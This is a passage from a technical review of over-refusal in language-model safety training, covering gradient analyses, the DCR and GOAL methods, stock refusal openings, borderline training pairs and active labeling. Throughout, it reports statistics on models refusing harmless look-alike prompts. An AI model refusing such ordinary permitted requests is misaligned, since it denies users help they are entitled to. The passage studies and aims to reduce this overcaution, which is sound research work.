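The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two gradients are long and point the same way. If the inner products with g_ref and g_help are 0.6 and 0.2, and η is 0.1, the margin rises by 0.04. Harmful examples push a look-alike towards refusal whenever their gradient has a larger inner product with g_ref than with g_help. Chen and colleagues found that this was usually the case on Llama 2.

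Their Proposition 1 splits this change into two parts, A and R. They stack the gradients of 200 harmful examples and use singular value decomposition to find the ten directions that account for most of the gradients' squared length. A is the part of (⟨g_ref, ḡ⟩ − ⟨g_help, ḡ⟩) that lies within these directions, and R is the rest. If A is larger than the absolute value of R, then A + R is positive, and a small enough step on the harmful examples raises the refusal margin.

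Across three models and five training epochs, the condition held for 70% to 84% of the look-alikes. The ten directions contained 82% to 89% of the squared length of the average harmful gradient. The predicted changes in margin correlated only weakly to moderately with the actual ones (0.24 to 0.37), so the mechanism is real but leaves much of the variation unexplained. The proposition covers only the push from harmful examples and does not determine whether it is stronger than the opposing push from correctly labelled look-alikes.

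### Separating harmful requests from look-alikes during training

Lu and colleagues try to reduce the similarity before safety training begins. Their method, DCR (Discernment via Contrastive Refinement), uses 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful requests. It adjusts the model so that hidden states from the same group move together and those from different groups move apart. The loss function, Circle loss, gives the most weight to pairs that the model still confuses. It acts on a middle layer, and the later layers stay frozen. Ordinary safety training follows, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals.

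Pushing the two hidden states, h and h′, apart can reduce K because it lowers an upper limit on K. This limit holds when the later layers are frozen and under some smoothness assumptions. Apart from a small error, it is proportional to hᵀQh′, where Q is a matrix that weights the components of the hidden states. Lowering the limit does not guarantee a lower K, since K may already have been well below it, but Lu and colleagues measured K again and found that it had fallen substantially.

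In tests by Lu and colleagues, DCR raised the share of OR-Bench's hard prompts that Llama 3 8B answered from 59% to 85%, while the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 93% to 91%. The model also lost some general ability, with accuracy on one science question test falling from 45% to 39%. Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they retested DCR against plain fine-tuning on data that included 100 look-alikes. DCR did better on the hard OR-Bench prompts with Llama 2 7B (73% against 66%) but worse on XSTest with Gemma 7B (72% against 81%). With the newer Qwen3-8B, it did no better on any of five over-refusal tests. Lu and colleagues had started from base models, whereas Chen and colleagues used chat models that already refused harmful requests. DCR was designed to come before safety training, so it may be less useful for models that have already been through it.

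Chen and colleagues' own method, GOAL, acts on the gradients during safety training. If P is the projection onto the ten harmful directions, GOAL replaces each look-alike's gradient g_help with

g_help − P·g_help

and leaves all other gradients unchanged. It also adds a contrastive loss similar to the one in DCR.

Removing part of the update that teaches the model to answer look-alikes can help because that part often raises the probability of the refusal more than that of the helpful answer. The removed part changes the refusal margin by η(⟨P·g_ref, P·g_help⟩ − ‖P·g_help‖²). This is positive if, within the ten directions, g_help has a larger inner product with g_ref than with itself, which can happen when g_ref is the longer of the two. Chen and colleagues found a positive change for 70% to 76% of held-out look-alikes. For the rest, the projection removes a part of the update that would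 have favored the helpful answer.

Controls on Llama 2 7B suggest that the choice of directions matters. After plain fine-tuning, the model answered 66% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Projecting away the ten harmful directions raised this to 72%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 77%. Projecting away ten random directions instead lowered it to 60%, and using ten directions from ordinary harmless examples lowered it to 51%. Halving the weight of the harmful examples gave 69%, but safe responses on JailbreakBench fell from 96% to 86%, whereas they stayed at 96% with GOAL. Three human raters judged 200 responses from each method and rated 76% of GOAL's as both helpful and correct, compared with 66.5% for plain fine-tuning, so the model was doing more than avoiding refusal phrases.

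### Stock refusal sentences

Many refusals in training data begin with nearly the same sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Chen and colleagues found that this repetition accounts for part of the gradient pattern, because it makes gradients more alike whatever the request. When they paired harmless requests with helpful answers, the top ten directions held 29% of the gradients' squared length. The figure rose to 57% when they paired the same requests with refusals, and to 78% when they paired harmful requests with those refusals.

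Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the effect of removing the stock refusal sentence. They divided each refusal into a *statement*, which declines the request, and a *rationale*, which explains what is wrong with it. They then fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the answers to the harmful requests. The training data included no over-refusal data.

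| Answers to harmful requests (Llama 3.1 8B) | XSTest safe prompts answered | OKTest look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Rationale naming the requested action | 80% | 72% | 5% |

Removing the opening statement cut refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 61% to 29%, and moving it to the end of the answer cut them to 40%. Models trained on rationales answered far more harmless look-alikes than models trained on statements alone, even when Kim and Kim shortened the rationales to one sentence, about as long as the statements. Length therefore does not explain the difference.

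Repeating the same opening in training responses appears to contribute to needless refusals as much as the refusal itself does. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the model answered only 44% of XSTest's safe prompts, nearly as few as with the refusal statement. With fifteen different refusal statements instead of one, it answered 55%, still fewer than with none. A model can apparently learn to connect a fixed opening with alarming words before it has learned much about the request as a whole. Kim and Kim also checked which part of 79 safe prompts most influenced the start of the answer. It was a risky word in 61% of cases when the training data included statements, and in no cases when it included only rationales.

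Kim and Kim also added the statement only to answers about requests that contained one chosen word, roughly 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for most other categories hardly changed. For "kill", it fell less, from 82% to 76%. The result for "money" is harder to interpret, because the share of money questions answered fell sharply whichever word they chose.

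Rationale-only training kept its advantage when the safety set grew from 256 examples to 512, 1,024 and 2,048, and in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Adding more refusals therefore did not fix the problem. Rationale-only training's effect on safety is less certain. Harmful compliance rose slightly on MaliciousInstruct but stayed about the same on average across four tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. The size of the rise depends on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, compliance rose from 2% to 6% with a larger Llama model as the judge, but from 0% to 2% with OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

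### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model can also represent two requests differently and still respond to them in the same way. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on Llama 2 7B's hidden states to distinguish harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random look-alike, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC rose from 0.61 at layer 1 to 0.86 at layer 13, then fell to 0.68 at layer 29, so much of the distinction available about halfway through the model had faded before the answer began.

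*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports a similar gap for harmful requests. Three models refused 88% of them in languages with plentiful training text, such as English and German, but only 44% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. The models' hidden states still separated harmful from harmless requests in those languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the languages tested. However, the harm scores were lower while the refusal threshold was unchanged, so fewer harmful requests scored high enough for the models to refuse them.

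The researchers built a classifier on the hidden states and used its output to decide whether to strengthen or remove the harm signal. In all three models, the harmful requests that the models still answered were closer to the classifier's boundary than those the method had corrected. The harmless requests that the models began to refuse were also close to the boundary, so better calibration or more examples near it should help with both kinds of error.

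Closeness to the boundary explained only some of the failures. The classifier had misjudged 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered. It had correctly recognised 68% of those that Qwen answered, and Qwen answered even with a stronger harm signal. Llama's failures were split about evenly between misjudged and correctly recognised requests. A better-placed threshold would therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but only about a third of Qwen's. These results concern translated harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, so the proportions may differ for look-alikes.

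### Are more borderline examples enough?

Over-refusal often persists after developers add correctly labeled look-alikes to the training data. The table shows the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that each model answered. In the rows from Lu and colleagues, the first results column is for safety training without look-alikes, and the special method is DCR. In the rows from Chen and colleagues, the first results column is for the original chat model, and the special method is GOAL.

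| Model and source | No look-alikes added | Look-alikes added with helpful answers | Special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (Lu and colleagues) | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Lu and colleagues) | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B (Lu and colleagues) | 59% | 59% | 85% |
| Gemma 7B (Chen and colleagues) | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B (Chen and colleagues) | 26% | 66% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B (Chen and colleagues) | 20% | 59% | 73% |
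| Qwen3 8B (Chen and colleagues) | 84% | 86% | 86% |

These figures don't settle whether near-threshold density is the main problem. The special methods usually do better without a larger supply of look-alikes, but Chen and colleagues used only 100 look-alikes, alongside 200 harmful and 200 ordinary requests, and never varied the number. On Llama 2 7B, training on this mixture lowered the average refusal margin by 0.31, while the gradient projection lowered it by only another 0.025. Most of the reduction there came from the examples, although some of it may be due to the ordinary requests rather than the look-alikes. Gemma gained less from the same data, but its learning rate was also one seventh as large.

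The XSTest scores from Lu and colleagues are harder to explain by a shortage of borderline examples. They added XSTest's look-alikes to the fine-tuning data and then tested the models on XSTest, yet the models still refused 25%, 26% and 16% of the safe prompts. If a model hasn't learned the examples it already has, adding more of the same kind is not the obvious fix. The data contained at most 250 look-alikes beside 1,000 refusals and 20,000 ordinary examples, so the look-alikes may have had too little influence or needed longer training. Spillover from the refusals would have the same effect. The keyword filter that scored the answers may also have counted some good answers as refusals.

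A real shortage looks different, as the simple model with one weight per feature illustrates. Suppose it trains on four harmful "kill" questions and one harmless one, each with its own distinguishing word, until it reaches the maximum-margin solution. On a scale where the harmful training questions score 1 and the harmless one scores −1, a new harmless "kill" question scores 0.55, so the model refuses it. With four harmless training questions the new one scores 0, and with eight it scores −0.32. In all three cases the model answers every harmless question it trained on, but it needs more harmless training questions to answer new ones reliably.

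The comparison between triggers and their looser versions shows that the kind of example matters too. Even with the close matches, the Llama 3 variant refused 59% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, perhaps because 248 rewrites of one harmful data set cover few of the test's subjects. Kim and Kim changed the refusal rate greatly without adding any look-alikes, so a shortage of them cannot be the only cause. Their results do not show how much the stock sentence would matter in a training set with plenty of look-alikes.

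Most plausibly, borderline examples are necessary, and repetitive refusals and spillover increase the number a developer needs. None of these studies tested this directly by training the same model with, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 look-alikes, with and without the gradient projection. If the over-refusal rates with and without the projection converged as examples were added, scarcity would explain most of the remaining over-refusal; if they stayed apart, the way the model learns from the examples would be a separate limit.

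These studies all used fairly small models. Xue and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Lu and colleagues 1.5 to 8 billion, Chen and colleagues 7 to 13 billion, and the low-resource study 7 to 9 billion. Their gains may not carry over to much larger models with far more extensive safety training. GOAL's advantage over plain fine-tuning on the hard OR-Bench prompts was 11 percentage points on Llama 2 7B but only 0.2 on the newer Qwen3-8B. The result for stock sentences is supported in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but only in base models that received a small amount of fine-tuning.

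### A diagnostic order

A developer can start with the cheapest checks and leave the purchase of new examples until last.

1. **Confirm the refusal.** A guard model may have blocked the request before the language model saw it. The scoring can also mislead. Kim and Kim's automatic judge counted 71% of one model's XSTest answers as compliant under one set of instructions and 81% under another, while human raters counted 74%.
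2. **Test the look-alikes from the training set.** If the model refuses many of them, check their labels, their weight and the length of training before collecting more. If it answers them but refuses new ones, the training set probably covers too little.
3. **Read the openings of the refusals.** If most begin the same way, retrain a copy on rationales that name the requested action. Kim and Kim needed only 256 safety examples to see a large effect.
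4. **Remove the harm from the harmful training requests.** If the model refuses the harmless rewrites, and refuses looser versions less often, it has probably learned refusal triggers. Harmless examples that closely match the harmful ones are then the best repair. If it also refuses maths problems, the ordinary examples are probably too uniform.
5. **Probe the hidden states.** If a middle layer separates held-out look-alikes from harmful requests but the model refuses both, a method such as DCR or GOAL may help. If no layer separates them, the model first needs examples that teach the distinction.
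6. **Add look-alikes in stages.** Double their number while keeping the rest of the training fixed, and measure both over-refusal and harmful compliance each time. A steady fall in over-refusal without a rise in harmful compliance points to a shortage. If over-refusal levels off while still high, the examples are of the wrong kind or another fault remains.

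## Building borderline examples

Ordinary traffic contains few borderline requests, so a developer who needs more usually has to make them. The developer sets a policy for one topic, writes requests on both sides of the line, checks the labels and answers, and then examines the rejected examples. López-Ávila and colleagues did most of this for political persuasion, using the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, and documented the mistakes along the way.

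### Fixing the policy within one topic

The rule "Refuse harmful political requests" is too vague to define a threshold. López-Ávila and colleagues write Ω for the set of all political requests and H for the subset the model should refuse, which ask for propaganda, incitement, demeaning content or targeted persuasion. The model should answer everything else in Ω, including requests for facts, history and explanation. A request for subjective discussion belongs in H only if it also asks for one of those four things.

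Another deployment could draw the line elsewhere. A civics tutor might have to refuse to write a one-sided speech that a campaign office would expect from its assistant. A ready-made guard model cannot determine where each deployment should draw the line. Llama Guard 3's elections category, for example, covers only false information about electoral systems and processes, not persuasion.

### Writing the pairs

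The pipeline first produces about 40,000 harmful requests. It divides politics into subtopics, lists several points for each, and writes requests on each point in the voice of one of 38 personas, from moderates to several kinds of radical. It assigns each request a target length and rewrites any that are too similar to earlier ones on the same point.

A second generator turns each harmful request into a boundary pair, which is two requests about the same event or institution. One asks for information and the other asks for something in H. The generator aims for a clear violation in 40% of the harmful halves, a borderline one in 40% and a mixture in the rest. In one published pair, the harmless half asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out a 2020 refugee policy. The harmful half tells the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation.

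These halves differ in form as well as intent, since one is a question and the other a command. The same is true of the other published pair. A model could classify all four requests correctly by answering questions and refusing commands, and boundary pairs are supposed to rule out shortcuts of this sort. A developer can block this one by writing four requests about each subject instead of two:

| | Question | Command |
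|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | What role did the agency play in the policy? | Summarise the agency's role in the policy. |
| **Refuse** | How can I make my neighbours despite the evidence believe the agency acted from malice? | Write a leaflet condemning the agency as malicious. |

An easy check is to train a simple classifier on surface features alone, such as the first word, length and punctuation. If it can separate the harmless halves from the harmful ones, the language model can probably use the same features.

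The length of the training requests also matters. López-Ávila and colleagues trained one model on the original harmful requests, whose lengths they had controlled, and another on the harmful halves of the pairs, whose lengths they had not controlled. The first model refused more of the political test requests at every length, and the gap was largest on requests of two to eight words.

Generators also make factual errors. The harmless half of the second published pair is a question about the effects of Pakistan's 2019 military coup, but there was no coup in Pakistan that year. The right answer corrects the premise, so checking only whether the model answered would miss the error.

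### Checking labels and answers

A training example can be wrong because its label misclassifies the request or because its answer doesn't match the label. López-Ávila and colleagues generated refusals by sending each harmful request to Qwen3-8B with an added instruction to refuse. WildGuard, a guard model, then checked that the response was a refusal. Qwen3-8B answered the harmless requests without any such instruction, and in some of the data sets WildGuard checked that it had not refused.

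These checks cover the answers much better than the labels. A request in a pair is labelled harmful because the generator was told to write a harmful one, and WildGuard's general categories can't confirm that it violates this particular policy. The researchers manually inspected ten examples per test set by default, without a second annotator. The held-out test pairs have the same weakness, so some apparent model errors on them may be labelling errors.

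A better procedure would be to give people a sample of both halves, in random order and without the intended labels, and ask them to apply the written policy. If their labels often differ from the intended ones, the developer should fix the generator or the policy before making thousands more pairs.

### Looking for what the pipeline discarded

After one attempt per request, 8,009 of the 40,293 harmful requests (19.88%) had no accepted refusal. In all but one of these cases, WildGuard classified the response as a non-refusal, even though the model had been instructed to refuse. Many pipelines would silently drop these requests. López-Ávila and colleagues suspect that they include the hardest examples, which is plausible, because a request that the model answers even when told to refuse is probably hard for the model to distinguish from a harmless one.

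In the one-number model, the effect of losing harmful training requests depends on which ones are lost. Suppose these requests are spread evenly between the threshold at 0.5 and the top of the scale at 1, with plenty of harmless ones just below 0.5. Losing a random fifth of the harmful requests increases the average distance from the threshold to the nearest one by only a quarter. But if the pipeline filters out the fifth closest to the threshold, it leaves no examples between 0.5 and 0.6. The learned boundary then settles near 0.55, and the trained model complies with a tenth of harmful requests.

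López-Ávila and colleagues tried two ways to supply refusals when the first attempt to generate one failed. *Escalate* repeats the attempt in up to four stages, with a stronger instruction in the later ones, and left only 79 requests (0.20%) without a refusal. *Graft* gives each failed request a general refusal borrowed from another request, which takes less compute but may add to over-refusal. In otherwise similar training mixtures, the model refused 25.2% of XSTest's safe prompts with Graft and 15.2% with single attempts. The difference could come from Graft's larger number of refusals or from their repetition, which Kim and Kim found to be harmful.

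There is little evidence so far that fuller coverage improves the boundary. After 12 epochs with the same general harmless data, Qwen3-8B refused 84% of harmful political requests with Escalate and 80% with Graft. A seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, refusing 54% with Escalate and 79% with Graft. Neither comparison isolates the rescued requests. A more direct test would measure refusals on new requests that fail the first attempt.

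Filters can discard harmless examples too. López-Ávila and colleagues also built FakeHarm, a set of harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about "targeted killing" for a paper on international relations. WildGuard rejected 157 of the 12,175 generated requests as harmful, and another 63 were dropped because the model did not give an acceptable answer. WildGuard rejected about 6% of the requests involving statistics or satire, but under 1% of those that relied on words with two meanings.

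The answer check is the more worrying filter because it removes harmless requests that the model already refuses. It did little harm here because Qwen3-8B rarely refused XSTest's safe prompts before training. Llama 2 refused many of them, so the check would have discarded many of the examples it most needed. Grafting can't fix this, because a helpful answer has to fit its own request. The developer would have to prompt the model again with an instruction to answer, or get the answer from a person or another model.

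It is therefore useful to save every rejected example with the reason it was rejected, and to compare rejection rates by subject, length and type. The first build of the political data kept no file of dropped requests, and the logs for Escalate do not record how many requests each stage rescued.

### Different losses for harmful and harmless examples

López-Ávila and colleagues train on the two sides differently. For a harmful request x with refusal y, they use the ordinary cross-entropy loss,

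−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎),

which falls as the model π gives more probability to each token of the refusal. For harmless requests, they use the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π₀, a frozen copy of the original model:

Σₜ Σᵥ π₀(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎) · log [π₀(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎)].

Here v runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when the two models make the same predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. Harmful examples therefore change the model, while harmless ones keep it close to its original behaviour.

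This works only if the original behaviour was good. Suppose a model can either answer or refuse, and the frozen copy answers a harmless request 98% of the time. If training has reduced this to 60%, the penalty is 0.42 and pushes the model back towards answering. But if the frozen copy answers only 40% of the time and training has raised this to 98%, the penalty is 1.68 and pushes the model back towards refusing. A developer whose model already over-refuses should use cross-entropy on helpful answers, or preference training.

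The source of the harmless answers also matters. López-Ávila and colleagues first used about 5,000 general requests with answers from SafeChain, a data set written by another model. They then kept almost all the requests but replaced the answers with Qwen3-8B's own, which WildGuard checked. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2% with single attempts and from 25.2% to 4.4% with Graft, but unsafe answers to harmful requests rose modestly.

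The KL formula may explain why, because it compares the two models after each partial answer y₍<ₜ₎. If another model wrote the answer, many of these comparisons follow text that Qwen3-8B would rarely produce. If Qwen3-8B wrote it, they follow text it is likely to produce when it refuses or complies. However, the replacement changed the source of the answers and added verification at the same time. For the harmless halves of the pairs, which Qwen3-8B had answered itself from the start, adding verification brought no significant further gain. This hints that the source matters more, though verification may have made little difference there because few of the unverified answers were refusals.

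### What the pairs changed

After four epochs of training on refusal data alone, completed with Escalate, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on harmful political requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Unsafe answers across three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But refusals of XSTest's safe prompts also rose from 2% to 74%, so the model had become cautious about almost everything and had not learned to separate harmful political requests from safe ones.

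Adding the harmless halves of 4,986 pairs to a different training mixture reduced refusals of the harmless halves of 1,539 held-out pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of the harmful halves also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the starting model only as a single-attempt run, but their figures and data counts suggest that it was trained on 32,405 refusals and 5,000 general harmless examples from SafeChain, rather than on refusals alone. The added halves therefore roughly doubled the number of harmless examples and made up about 12% of the final mixture.

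The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. It had learned to separate the two kinds of request better, not just become more lenient, although it may have done so partly by their form. The log-odds of refusal, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a refusal rate p, fell by 2.43 for harmless requests but by only 0.46 for harmful ones. An equal fall of 2.43 would have cut the refusal rate for harmful requests to about 50%.

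Results after 12 epochs show how local the improvement was:

| Model and training data | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused | XSTest safe prompts refused | Unsafe answers on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, refusals only | 95.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, refusals and general harmless data | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, the same plus pair halves | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 18.2% |
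| DeepSeek-R1 7B, refusals and general harmless data | 85.3% | 82.0% | 18.0% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, the same plus pair halves | 81.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 44.0% |

The first row uses Escalate and the others use Graft, so the first is not an exact baseline for the second. Even so, the model trained with general harmless data refused far less often on XSTest, though it still refused more than half of the harmless political questions. Adding the pair halves eliminated most of the refusals on political questions and left XSTest unchanged. The general harmless data also reversed much of the broader safety improvement from refusal training, and the pair halves had almost no further effect on it.

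López-Ávila and colleagues found that adding FakeHarm to refusal-only data reduced refusals on XSTest. In the text, they report that unsafe answers also fell, but in a figure caption they report a rise from near zero. A rise is more plausible, because refusal-only training had left almost no unsafe answers to reduce.

The effect of the pairs is much larger than random variation between training runs. For three mixtures that the researchers trained with two random seeds, the refusal rate on harmless halves differed between seeds by at most 6.5 percentage points. It is too early to generalise more widely, though, because all of the tests concern political persuasion. The researchers built a similar data set about religion but have not tested a model on it. Since the political pairs did not help on XSTest, developers will probably need new pairs for each topic.

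### Generating prompts that models refuse

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, cover far more subjects, with 16,000 harmless requests that look harmful, spread over 44 categories, but they do not write boundary pairs. They first extract the people, places, objects and ideas from existing harmful prompts to give the generator varied material. Then several language models work in a loop:

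1. A generator writes a request that looks unsafe but is harmless.
2. A discriminator judges whether it is really safe and explains its decision.
3. Four other models try to answer the request, and it stays in the running only if at least one refuses.
4. An orchestrator decides whether the request is both alarming and harmless.

If the request fails, the generator uses the discriminator's explanation to write a new version that is meant to look more dangerous without being harmful.

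This loop keeps the requests that a check for helpful answers would discard. The model being trained doesn't need to be able to answer them, because a separate model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the training answers. However, those answers are not in the trained model's own words, which may matter given the SafeChain result.

FalseReject's prompts are harder than those in older tests. Eight models refused about 41% of its test prompts on average, compared with 12% of XSTest's and 6% of a sample from OR-Bench's full set. Some of this difficulty may come from doubtful labels. The discriminator has instructions to lean towards "safe" in ambiguous cases, and humans annotated only the 1,100 test prompts, not the 15,000 training prompts. One test prompt asks which emotional triggers make supporters of the Democratic Party more compliant with campaign messages. Such a request could well warrant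 refusal under the policy of López-Ávila and colleagues. Merging data sets without checking them against one policy can therefore place contradictory examples beside the threshold.

The answers in FalseReject distinguish safe and unsafe readings of the request, respond to the safe one in detail and add a caution about the other. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples plus 1,300 from FalseReject and compared them with models trained on general examples alone. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that received a full or safe partial answer.

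| Model | OR-Bench hard subset, without → with FalseReject | FalseReject test, without → with FalseReject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45% → 65% | 57% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 77% | 66% → 99% |

For both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the gains on OR-Bench are substantial but smaller than those on FalseReject's own test. For Llama 3 8B, they are about half as large. The near-perfect score on FalseReject is probably due in part to the shared style of its training and test prompts.

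The examples also made some models safer. After training on general reasoning examples alone, Llama 3 8B refused or gave a safe partial answer to only 17% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Adding FalseReject's reasoning examples to the mixture raised this to 100%. Although FalseReject's prompts are nominally harmless, their answers teach the model to withhold the dangerous part.

But this scoring cannot locate a boundary, because a safe partial answer counts as a success for both harmless and harmful prompts. A model that gave one to every request would score 100% on both. The training answers are also safe partial answers. Anyone using FalseReject to adjust a refusal boundary should therefore report refusals, partial answers and full answers separately.

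### Selecting prompts by their position inside the model

RASS, the method of Pan and colleagues, generates many candidate prompts and uses the target model's hidden states to choose among them. It first computes the average positions of clearly harmful and clearly harmless reference prompts in a simplified version of the hidden-state space. The difference between the two averages is a *steering vector*, the direction between harmful and harmless prompts. RASS scores each candidate by comparing its position with the harmful average and the steering vector, and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

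Scoring is faster than checking for over-refusal directly because it takes a single pass of the prompt through the model, whereas a direct check requires a full answer and a judge. However, the method requires access to the model's internals and assumes that a straight line separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not always hold.

One test of RASS compared training prompts it selected with prompts drawn at random from the candidates. Preference training on random prompts reduced Llama 2's refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard subset from 76.5% to 75.1%, and training on RASS prompts reduced it to 73.8%. For Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 52.3% to 50.8% with random prompts and 49.5% with RASS prompts. RASS did better both times, but only by 1.3 percentage points. The comparison does not measure how often the models comply with harmful requests,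 so a slight general shift towards leniency could produce the same figures.

The way Pan and colleagues built the preference pairs may have limited the gains. They marked GPT-4o's answer as better and the target model's own answer as worse. When the target model had already answered helpfully, such a pair would train it to write more like GPT-4o but give it no information about when to refuse. This may have happened often, since Llama 2 refused only about a third of the prompts in MORBench, the test set that RASS selected. Keeping only prompts that the model refuses would avoid the problem but lose some of the speed.

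In May 2025, Pan and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the paper because of mistakes in the training results for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 and in the plots of hidden states. The figures above come from the revised text of September 2025. Pan and colleagues published the paper at the EMNLP conference that November with the same main claims in its abstract as in the withdrawn version, so the correction concerned the supporting results and not the method or its stated conclusions.

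### Keeping training and test examples apart

Generated examples can resemble the test too closely even when no prompt appears in both. López-Ávila and colleagues took their held-out pairs from an earlier version of the same pipeline, and they have not completed a full search for near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues drew their source material partly from XSTest, OR-Bench and SORRY-Bench, then tested on OR-Bench and SORRY-Bench. RASS rewrites harmful prompts with instructions adapted from OR-Bench and also reports results on OR-Bench. In each case, a model may score well partly because it has learned patterns specific to the generator.

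It is safest to separate training and test data before generating any examples. A developer can assign each event, institution or other subject to either training or testing, then use all the requests about it only for that purpose. At least one test should also come from people or from an unrelated generator.

Automatic removal of near-duplicates can break up good boundary pairs, because their two halves are similar by design. Zhang and colleagues remove prompts whose embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning) are too similar. This kind of filter could delete one half of the closest pairs and leave the loosest pairs intact. Developers should therefore compare each pair with other pairs and with the test set, but not compare its two halves with each other.

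## Choosing which examples to label

A generator can write tens of thousands of requests near a policy line, but people have time to label only a few hundred carefully. *Active learning* uses the current model to choose which ones to label. It usually starts with a large pool of unlabelled requests, obtains labels for one or a few, and uses the result to choose the next. Passive learning, the usual alternative, labels requests drawn at random.

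### Binary search and random labels

Suppose each request has a harm score between 0 and 1, the threshold lies at an unknown point on this scale, and every label is correct. Labeling n random requests leaves a gap between the highest-scoring safe request and the lowest-scoring harmful one, and a boundary in the middle of that gap misses the threshold by 1/(2n) on average. A mean error of 0.001 therefore takes about 500 labels, most of which lie too far from the threshold to affect the boundary.

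Binary search avoids this waste. It starts with a request at 0.5. If the label is "refuse", the threshold is below 0.5 and the next request to label is at 0.25; otherwise it is at 0.75. Each label halves the interval that can contain the threshold. After nine labels, the middle of the interval is within 0.001 of the threshold. Ten times the accuracy would take 5,000 labels on random requests, but only three or four more labels with binary search.

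The same saving is available when the requests come from an existing pool. If a developer sorts 500 unlabelled requests by harm score, the labels can switch from "answer" to "refuse" in 501 places, and nine labels are enough to find the right one. The boundary then falls exactly where all 500 labels would have put it. Active learning saves labels, but it still needs borderline requests in the pool. If the pool contains nothing between 0.4 and 0.6, the search finds that gap quickly, but the boundary can still be off by 0.1 until someone collects or writes the missing requests.

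Binary search also needs the labels to follow a simple order, so that a refusal at 0.5 implies a refusal at 0.7. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) recounts a 2005 result by Dasgupta. With noise-free labels, active learning finds a single threshold with very few labels, but in the worst case it is essentially no better than random labelling at finding an interval, such as a stretch of harmful requests with harmless ones on both sides. If the stretch is 0.01 wide, the learner needs on the order of a hundred labels to hit it, because each "answer" label before that rules out only a small part of the scale. Safety data contain similar pockets, such as the harmless question about killing a Python process, which is surrounded by violent-sounding questions that the model should refuse.

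### Uncertainty sampling

Real requests do not arrive with a harm score, so there is no midpoint to label. *Uncertainty sampling* instead asks for labels on the examples about which the current model is least sure. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) calls it the most commonly used selection strategy and gives a simple measure of uncertainty,

u(x) = 1 − p(ŷ | x),

where ŷ is the label that the model considers most probable for request x. A request with a 97% chance of the label "refuse" scores 0.03, and one with a 55% chance scores 0.45. With two labels, the score cannot exceed 0.5, which it reaches at the learned boundary. The procedure has five steps:

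1. Label a small random sample that contains both harmful and harmless requests.
2. Train the model on all the labels collected so far.
3. Compute u(x) for every request still in the pool.
4. Have people label the requests with the highest scores.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the budget runs out or when accuracy on a separate random sample stops improving.

In step 4, developers usually label examples in batches because retraining after every label is slow. Many of the highest-scoring examples may be rewordings of the same request, so it helps to group similar requests and take only a few from each group.

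In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used a tool of this kind to sort messages from an online game into categories, with 100 to 200 labels per category. They noticed that the tool eventually selected many edge cases, such as messages that mixed English with another language. This observation is informal, but it matches what the method should do.

### How label noise reduces the saving

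Binary search depends on every answer being right. Suppose the threshold is at 0.3 and an annotator wrongly marks the request at 0.5 as harmless. The search moves to the upper half of the scale, where every later label is "refuse". It closes in on 0.5, so the error never falls below 0.2 however many labels follow. A long run of identical answers is a warning sign. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the remaining interval, eight "refuse" labels in a row should happen only once in 256 searches. One wrong label among 500 random ones does much less damage if training puts the boundary where it contradicts the fewest labels.

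Asking several people about each request protects against slips. Near the threshold, however, competent annotators may really disagree, and repetition then becomes expensive. Suppose 55% of annotators would call a certain prompt harmful. With n labels, the 95% confidence interval for this share extends about 1.96·√(0.25/n) to either side of the observed value. It excludes an even split only if this distance is less than 0.05, which requires

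n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384 labels on one prompt.

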